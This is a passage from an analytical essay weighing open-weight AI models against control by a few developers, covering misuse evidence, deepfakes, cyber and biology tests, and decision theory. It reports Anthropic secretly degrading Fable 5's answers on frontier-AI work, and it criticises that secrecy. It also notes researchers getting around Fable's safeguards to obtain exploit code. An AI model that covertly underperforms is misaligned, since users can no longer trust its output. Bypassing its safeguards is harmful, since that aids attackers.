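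Boudreau used data on 21 handheld systems from 1990 to 2004 to estimate how each policy affected the rate at which new devices appeared. Giving independent hardware makers more access made development up to five times as fast, depending on how much access the owner granted and how. Giving up control as well increased the rate further, but the effect was only about a tenth as large.

This is good evidence for the critic, since most of the extra devices came from letting outsiders in. Boudreau's later study, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance* (2017), also found that most successful owners in early mobile computing opened their systems to outside developers while still coordinating the whole. But the policy that is best for the owner may not produce the most value for everybody.

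The comparison with AI is imperfect. Owners chose their own policies, so if struggling owners were the ones who gave up control, the estimate would understate the benefit of doing so. Fivefold is also the top of Boudreau's range. He counted new devices, which manufacturers could make without changing the operating system. The table's rows on fine-tuning and internals concern changes to the model itself, so a similar count would miss most of their benefits.

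"Control" also means something different for handheld systems and AI models. Owners who gave up control of a handheld system let others influence its future. A company that publishes a model's weights gives outsiders full control of their copies, but it still decides what its next model will be like. Moonshot therefore gave up less control than those owners when it released Kimi K3, although K3's users gained a freedom that licensed makers of Palm devices never had.

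### What companies use when they can choose

If most uses required the weights, companies would probably do much of their work with open-weight models. Kostanyan cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' production use of language models through APIs. Production use means use in finished products and daily work rather than trials, and an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. All other providers, open and closed, share the remaining 12% or so.

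Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, published the estimate in 2025, before the release of Kimi K3. Its figure leaves out models that companies run on their own machines, where the weights matter most. The download records from Hugging Face have the opposite bias, since they leave out hosted use. They reflect much work on adapters and repackaged files, which nobody can make without the weights, but a hosted model is enough for the writing, practical advice and programming that people mostly want from ChatGPT and Claude.

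The two sets of figures suggest that people mostly rent models when they want to apply them and download models when they want to change them. Neither set measures the discovery of uses, though, and companies may prefer closed models simply because they perform better.

### Anthropic's hidden limit

The strongest reply to the critic is that a user with hosted access depends on someone else's permission. Two events three days apart in June 2026 showed how quickly the terms of that access can change.

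Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, said that Fable would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, but Willison (2026) preserved it. The affected work included building pipelines for the first stage of a model's training, building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing specialised AI chips. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer, for instance by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal activity. The card said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

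Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, but said it was unsure how severe this risk was. According to the system card, the subject of a request triggered the limit, so an academic studying training methods could have set it off too, although commentators often describe the policy as aimed at people training rival systems.

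Researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the policy would hinder people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He probably overstated its reach, because the examples all concern building large models. But Fable's separate biology safeguards openly restricted some medical research, and only Anthropic could measure how often any of its filters caught the wrong people.

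Anthropic apologised on 10 June, a day after the release, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but stopped hiding it. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the announcement that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The system card of 11 June describes the new arrangement, which covers the same three kinds of work.

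For someone looking for uses, the secrecy did more damage than the limit itself. A user whose request is openly refused knows to try another model, but one who is secretly given a poor answer may conclude that AI can't do the task and abandon a good idea. Only a small share of traffic was affected, but nobody working on AI training could tell whether a bad answer was the best the model could do.

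### The suspension of Fable 5

The second event affected far more people. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

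Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the government had ordered it to cut off only foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says it tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found they could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It said the letter had given no details of the security concern. It also said governments should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

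On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Fable's users had been without it for nearly three weeks, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two in the title *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The suspension stopped every kind of work on the two models. Google Cloud advertises that Fable can work on a task for days, and any such task in progress that Friday evening would have stopped partway. People could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model, so those with ordinary tasks lost only quality and time. Anyone with a downloaded open-weight model could carry on as before.

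Fable also returned with tighter limits, so it did slightly less for some users than before. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it admitted that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine programming.

### How the risk of withdrawal discourages a search

Three weeks without a model is a nuisance for most users. The greater loss may be the projects that people never start because they can't count on keeping access.

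Suppose a team needs 24 months and $100,000 to develop a new use for a model, and success would be worth $150,000. Each month there is a 2% chance that the team permanently loses access to the model. The chance of keeping access for all 24 months is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, so the expected payoff is roughly $92,000. Because this is less than the project's cost, a sensible team would not start, even though it would probably have kept its access.

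Now suppose that the team could switch to a slightly weaker model and still earn $90,000. The expected value becomes 0.62 × $150,000 + 0.38 × $90,000, or about $127,000, and the project is worth doing. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an open-weight model can help people who never download it, by giving users of hosted models a fallback that no developer can take away. A rival hosted model can also be a fallback, unless the same government order or company policy removes it too.

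Developers have commercial reasons to keep ordinary customers connected. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who argues that laboratories recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Every week of lost sales hurts them. Developers have much less incentive to keep customers who may become competitors, the group that Anthropic's hidden limit affected. The incentive also doesn't protect customers against a government.

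In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski thinks Anthropic's real mistake behind the hidden limit was assuming that the decision was its to make. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the consent of a few companies to work with the best systems.

Shevlane anticipated part of this complaint. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so that developers would not decide alone. He also argued that publishing weights gives each user the freedom to use a model as they like, but no say in how others use it. June's suspension shows a weakness in the first suggestion. A government made the decision instead of the developer, and users lost access within hours, without any say. Outside control makes access more secure only if the outside body must give reasons and follow a known procedure.

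### Which searches need the weights

Premise 3 is false for the most common kind of discovery, in which a person tries a model on a problem at work. That person needs an account, a reasonable price and honest answers. Having the weights would add expense and trouble. Boudreau's results also suggest this.

Finding uses requires the weights when the work involves experimenting freely on a model's internals or training it in ways the developer won't offer. The weights are also necessary for work in places without an internet connection, and for studies that need an identical model for longer than any company will keep it running. Work with private data or on topics a model refuses to discuss requires them only some of the time, because a hosting company with stricter privacy terms or a model with different refusals may be enough.

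Even these searches don't always need the weights of the best model. Because open-weight models lag by only a few months, a researcher studying a model's internals can usually work on one that is slightly out of date. Concentration of frontier weights completely blocks only those discoveries that require both access to weights and abilities that no open-weight model has yet. There are probably few such discoveries at any one time. But if developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models, researchers who need weights would be stuck with the last model published, and users of hosted models would lose their most dependable alternative.

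## The same search finds harmful uses

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or a government decides, which protects honest users and criminals alike from losing access. Some users will look for ways to hurt people, and others will do damage by accident. People who want to restrict the strongest models can therefore accept that dispersed users are inventive and still reject premise 4, which says that the gains from wide access outweigh the harm.

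### The case for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the case at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, and thought the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to enable the most extreme harms. But they were concerned that models they expected soon might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They concluded that developers should not openly release some of these models, "at least not initially", though release might become safe later, once society was more resilient and safety methods had improved.

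Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and repair its faults. Seger and colleagues give four reasons to expect the opposite for very capable models. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and train it to do new things. Attackers also learn about weaknesses they would not easily have found without publication. Those weaknesses are slow and expensive to research, and rarely simple to repair. Finally, a developer cannot make everyone with a copy install a repair.

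Dario Amodei takes a more guarded position in the statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He sees no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he thinks it makes no difference to that danger whether the weights are public. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, because their use is hard to restrict or monitor and they cannot be withdrawn. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to use the results to determine whether open ones are more dangerous.

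Like the chipmakers who signed the open letter, Anthropic has money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. It reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules made in the name of safety protect the largest companies from competition. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that Amodei's preferred remedies, which include limits on chip sales and a crackdown on distillation, favour whoever already owns the computing power.

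### One holder can be enough

The formula for the chance that somebody in a crowd finds a good use also gives the chance that somebody causes a disaster. Suppose that each holder of a powerful model independently has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe. With a million holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a hundred holders it is 0.01%.

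Searching for harmful uses is easier than searching for beneficial ones in two ways. First, an attacker doesn't need anyone else to adopt a method, whereas a nurse's new method does little good until other wards adopt it. Second, although a crowd whose members copy one another is bad at discovering new uses, an attacker can do plenty of damage with a copied method.

The result depends heavily on assumptions that the example leaves out or simply makes up.

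| Holders | Yearly chance that each attempts a catastrophe | Attempts that defences stop | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | None | 63% |
| 100 | 1 in a million | None | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | None | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | None | 63% |

A million holders would be as safe as a hundred only if defences stopped 99.99% of attempts. That may be realistic for some kinds of attack and hopeless for others. Nobody knows the chance that any one holder will cause a catastrophe, and two people who put it at one in a million and one in a billion will disagree about almost everything that follows. The last row of the table allows for a hundred holders who are far more dangerous than ordinary people, as a government or a very large company might be. But the table treats every catastrophe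 as equally bad, although a powerful holder could probably do more harm than a lone attacker.

### What a developer cannot take back

Hosted access lets a developer correct its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024). People had used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of a famous singer, and Microsoft quickly fixed the model. Nobody could fix the open image model Stable Diffusion in the same way, because users can remove any safeguard from their own copies. A developer can ask websites to stop offering an open model's weights, but people who already have them can keep them and pass them on.

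Premise 1 also gives the critics an argument, because a small group that cannot foresee the good uses of a model cannot foresee all the harmful ones either. OpenAI could respond to the unexpected misuses of GPT-3 because the model ran on its own service. Unforeseen misuse is also a problem for Amodei's proposal. If some abilities come to light only after a million people have tried a model, as he once suggested, safety tests before release will miss some dangers. With an open-weight model, the first million users arrive after the developer has lost control of it.

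Suppose a model has an unexpected harmful use that costs its victims $100 million a year. If the developer notices and blocks it after three months, the total harm is $25 million. If the weights are public and society needs five years to build a defence, the total is $500 million. A developer gains more from being able to reverse its decisions when it knows less about its model.

Delay can also do harm. A developer that withholds a model's weights this year can publish them next year, but a treatment found later won't help a patient who has already died. A hosted service, meanwhile, limits harm only if its developer notices the misuse. Not knowing how people will use a model is a good reason to prefer reversible decisions, but it isn't evidence that the unknown uses are mostly good or mostly bad.

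### The most optimistic developer decides

When several developers have models of similar strength, any one of them can make that capability available to everyone by publishing its model's weights, even if the others choose not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why letting each member of a group act alone in this way leads to too many harmful actions, even if everyone means well.

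"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because estimates contain errors, the highest of several is usually too high, and the most optimistic member acts. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

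In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With *N* people, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, or about 50% with four people.

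The same model can show what happens to good releases, for which *V* is +1.

| Developers able to release a model | Someone releases the harmful model (*V* = −1) | Nobody releases the beneficial model (*V* = +1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 82% | Almost never |

Having more developers makes it nearly certain that someone will release the good model, as supporters of decentralised creativity want, but someone will probably release the harmful one too. This problem is worst in doubtful cases. If *V* is −3, so the harm is three times the size of a typical error, ten developers release the model only 1.3% of the time. The curse is therefore a weaker reason to fear the release of a model that almost everybody can see is terrible, provided the developers really want what is best for the world.

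Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, or each could consider what it would imply if they were the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be at least 1, rather than merely above zero.

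The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 similarly depended on the consent of both Anthropic and the American government. If every use of a model needs permission from several gatekeepers, the most pessimistic one determines which uses are allowed.

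*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Developers are also less independent than their model assumes, because they watch one another. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, describes near-conformity among American companies in the summer of 2025. OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS for release partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, and Meta suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. A year later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so the restraint of most developers did little to limit what people could download.

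### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from cheap and common materials. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were easy to make, a government might close physics departments and keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it, and before long someone would destroy a city.

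The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
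- People have very different motives, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

The few people in the third feature correspond to the holder who causes the catastrophe in the probability example. Such people can do only limited damage when a technology is hard to use. An AI model could change this without being a black ball itself, by speeding up the discovery of one or helping untrained people use it. One of Bostrom's partial remedies resembles hosted access. A few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, instead of everyone being allowed to buy a machine that makes it.

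Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the case for worldwide surveillance and stronger global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

Bostrom's argument also offers less support for restricting AI models than it first appears to. In his example of easily made bombs, secrecy fails because others make the same discovery. Keeping frontier weights in a few companies would likewise only delay a dangerous capability. Bostrom thinks general protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone, which would bring severe dangers of its own. Restricting weights could still give people time to prepare for a particular threat, but the delay is useful only if somebody prepares.

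### Deepfakes made with open image models

The arguments so far depend on invented numbers, but researchers have measured some actual harm. The clearest evidence concerns deepfakes (realistic artificial images of real people), particularly sexual ones made without the person's consent.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Civitai, a website for sharing image models, hosted almost 35,000 downloadable variants labelled as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants from Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Many of the labels and descriptions on Civitai hinted at sexual use. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

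Most of these variants are the same kind of adapter that gave the clearest sign of outside creativity in Hugging Face's download records. As with the beneficial variants, making one takes little money or skill, and most makers earn almost nothing. Together, the makers of the harmful variants received roughly $1,500 in tips on Civitai. About half of the 2,804 people who uploaded celebrity variants uploaded just one, while a single user uploaded 975.

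For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they judged each variant's purpose from its name, label and description. A download could lead to thousands of images or none, and the counts miss privately shared variants. Even so, this is direct evidence of large-scale harm, and wide access to weights is a major cause. People could already fake such images with photo-editing software, but an adapter lets someone without editing skills produce as many as they like.

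Hosting sites also affect how far the harm spreads. The researchers found 197 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai, although they filtered the two sites differently. Hugging Face's rules forbid depictions of people without their consent, while Civitai's are vaguer. Civitai does forbid photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no variants designed to produce them.

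### The lag in cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

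The new estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. It performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The second comparison is weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it matched.

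Safeguards barely interfered with the tests of the open models. AISI calls the risk from releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model "persistent and irreversible". It also lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting and safety research, and does not recommend a ban.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

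| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained full control of the target program | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from those models.

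The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that an open model has reached a worrying level of skill, but they do not measure how much crime K3 has caused or will cause. The assessment is also preliminary and predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the largest jumps in capability that AISI had observed came from two closed models in April 2026, and it warned that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

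### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the most frightening case and the one with the least direct evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

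Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. When the researchers combined all the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the chance of success.

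So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It used models from the summer of 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. The researchers say the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk. However, the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the participants' access was closer to that of someone with an open-weight model than someone with an ordinary account. They still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

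By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) finds that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and solving laboratory problems. Both findings can be true, because a model may give excellent advice that a beginner cannot recognise or carry out by hand. Experienced biologists might gain more, but the trial did not include any.

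The trial measured how beginners did on average, but the fear of catastrophe is about one very unusual person among a great many, and a trial of 153 people cannot rule out such a person. The trial does suggest that practical skill was still a substantial barrier with the models of mid-2025. Safeguards on open models add little to that barrier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and that people who run it themselves can bypass its safeguards.

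### How much harm a release adds

Evidence that criminals use open models does not by itself show that releasing the models made things worse, because the criminals might have managed without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore recommend estimating the marginal risk of each release. Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
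2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own assessments, they judged the marginal risk from automated detection of software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual deepfakes to be considerable and thought the harm would be difficult to prevent.

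The deepfake study a year later supports the second judgement, but the first should be re-examined. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. K3's performance in the simulated attack does not prove those assumptions wrong, but the first judgement depends on them much more now that an open model can sometimes complete such an attack unaided.

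The answer also depends on what a new model is compared with. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and K3 scored 32%, so K3 adds 8 percentage points for anyone who already has GLM-5.2. If each of the next five open models also added 8 points, the score would reach 72%. If each model is compared only with the previous one, small marginal risks could add up to a large one without any single release standing out. But comparing a new model with a world without AI overstates the risk it adds, because this counts abilities that are already public.

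Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. The test can estimate the known part of H, but premise 4 also requires an estimate of G and some allowance for surprises.

### Building defences instead of withholding models

Narayanan and Kapoor use this reasoning in their Princeton Engineering article to recommend acting against misuse and the platforms that distribute harmful images, rather than regulating the development and release of models. This is partly because they found very little evidence in 2024 that open language models helped criminals more than closed models or ordinary tools did. They accepted that open image models had caused real harm, but thought there were already too many cheap ones to police effectively.

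Brooks extends the argument to frontier models. He concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. But a harmful request is only one step in most attacks. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control access to the materials for dangerous weapons. He writes that when people learned to use fire, they shared it and also wrote fire codes and built fire engines. He would allow open release by default and restrict it only where there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He would also accept independent tests before release.

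Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The deepfake evidence shows how his approach can fail, since hosting sites had rules and could remove files, but tens of thousands of variants still appeared. The approach might work if sites did what Hawkins and colleagues recommend, which is to enforce their rules more consistently, ask for evidence of consent and ban the small group of people responsible for many of the uploads. These measures don't require taking image models away from everyone else.

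Wide access could also strengthen defence, as the open letter published by Microsoft argues. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers search for them with equal skill. A defender will find any given flaw first about 99% of the time. But attackers still have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 100 first, and one may be all they need. Having many defenders greatly reduces the number of openings but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

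Defenders have some further advantages. They can inspect their own systems, while an outside attacker often has to guess what is inside. Google has used language models to help explain what malicious files do, and other researchers have used them to extend automatic testing of open-source software. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in. Amodei does not deny that defenders benefit, but he objects to assuming that they always benefit more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

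### Why software and biology differ

Once defenders find a flaw in a program, its maker can write a fix and send it to millions of machines within hours. Anyone who installs the fix is safe from that attack, however many copies of the attacking model exist. A burst of attacks can speed up repairs by showing which flaws matter. Protection is uneven because some hospitals and factories rarely update their old equipment, but the damage from each flaw usually ends eventually.

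Nobody can update human bodies in this way. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with an equally good model might design a vaccine in a day, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

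A biological attack also faces obstacles that a cyberattack doesn't. A cyberattack can run entirely on computers, and an AI agent can retry a failed step at once. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and most beginners in the laboratory trial failed even with the equipment provided. A society that relies on resilience can build on these obstacles, for example by having companies check DNA orders. The obstacles would matter less if AI systems learned to guide beginners through practical work or to run automated laboratories.

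Premise 4 may therefore hold for one field and fail for another. In software, many defenders and fast repairs could make wide access worthwhile even if attacks increase. In biology, a single successful attack could outweigh a very large number of benefits, so a small rise in its probability matters much more. But a general-purpose model comes as one set of weights, so a developer that publishes them to help programmers also publishes any information about viruses that they encode. Amodei mentions recent research on modular training as a promising way to make open weights safer. Until developers have a reliable way to do this, they have to base the decision to release a model on its most dangerous capability rather than its average one.

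## How control by a few can become dangerous

A developer that withholds its model's weights because others could use them to do harm still has the power to do that harm itself. Supporters of decentralised creativity usually object that withholding weights prevents good uses. An argument that concentration is dangerous has to show that it leaves people less safe or less free, not just that they miss out on benefits.

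Control by a few could become dangerous in at least four ways. Weaknesses could go unfixed because outsiders had no chance to look for them. A flaw in one model could affect everyone who relies on it at once. The company running a model could shut out, censor or steer its users. Or a small group could use the strongest models to seize political power.

### Weaknesses that outsiders never get to look for

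Howard asks how much safer people would feel if leading academics in computer security and biological weapons could study the strongest models and publish their work than if only a handful of people at one company had full access. He quotes a warning from AI and policy groups at Stanford and Princeton that if researchers cannot examine closed models, security flaws may go unnoticed until they cause harm. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building frontier models partly by saying that nobody can study the risks properly without the best models. If that is true, people outside those companies who work on the risks presumably need access to the best models too.

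Control by a few becomes dangerous when the developer's staff miss a weakness in a model, or in a system that a model could attack. Someone outside would have found it but lacks the necessary access, so an attacker finds it first. This applies premises 1 to 3 to defence, so the danger depends on them. If the developer's testers found nearly everything, or if outsiders could do the same work with ordinary accounts, withholding the weights would reduce protection very little.

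Even if the premises are true, publishing the weights may not make people safer. Suppose the developer's staff have a 70% chance of finding a weakness, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding it if the staff miss it. The chance of an attack is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If the developer publishes the weights and outside researchers find 60% of what the staff miss, the chance that no defender finds the weakness falls to 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. But attackers can study the weights too. If their chance of finding a weakness that defenders miss rises to 50%, the chance of an attack is 0.12 × 0.5, which is still 6%. In this example, publication makes people safer only if the attackers' chance stays below 50%.

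Howard suggests that defenders use AI to identify equipment that needs protection, such as a laboratory printer that makes DNA. He reasons that "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it". He admits that securing every such printer would be a big job, but thinks restricting all the world's computers would be a much bigger one. However, one government team with a good model could probably identify the printers that need protection. Wide access to good models matters more for finding weaknesses in a particular factory or hospital, which only the people who work there know well enough to describe.

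### One flaw shared by everyone

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. By analogy, researchers speak of algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure caused by a flaw in its model. If every hospital uses a different model and the flaws are unrelated, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and the others can take their patients. If they all use one model, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other year. Both arrangements average ten failures a year, but the second can produce a national emergency.

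Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can also make a group's decisions worse overall in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate for each user in isolation. Suppose a good candidate applies to five employers whose recruiters each wrongly reject her 20% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A model that wrongly rejects only 10% of good candidates is better for any single employer. But if all five use it, they all make the same decision, so her chance of five rejections is 10%, more than 300 times as high.

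*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation, and measures it by comparing how often every decision-maker fails the same person with the rate expected if their decisions were independent. If two employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, 4% of applicants will be rejected by both. If the actual figure is 12%, the ratio is 3. The researchers also tested systems built on shared vision and language models, and were surprised to find that sharing a model did not always make outcomes more alike.

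Using several models offers protection only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected from guessing. Among 349 open models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% from guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

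Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The comparison with random ranking exaggerates the problem, because excellent recruiters working independently would also tend to turn down the same unsuitable people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who found that monoculture can also help applicants find suitable matches, while making outcomes much more variable for those at high risk. Employers still hire about the same number of people, and applicants who get several offers can choose between them.

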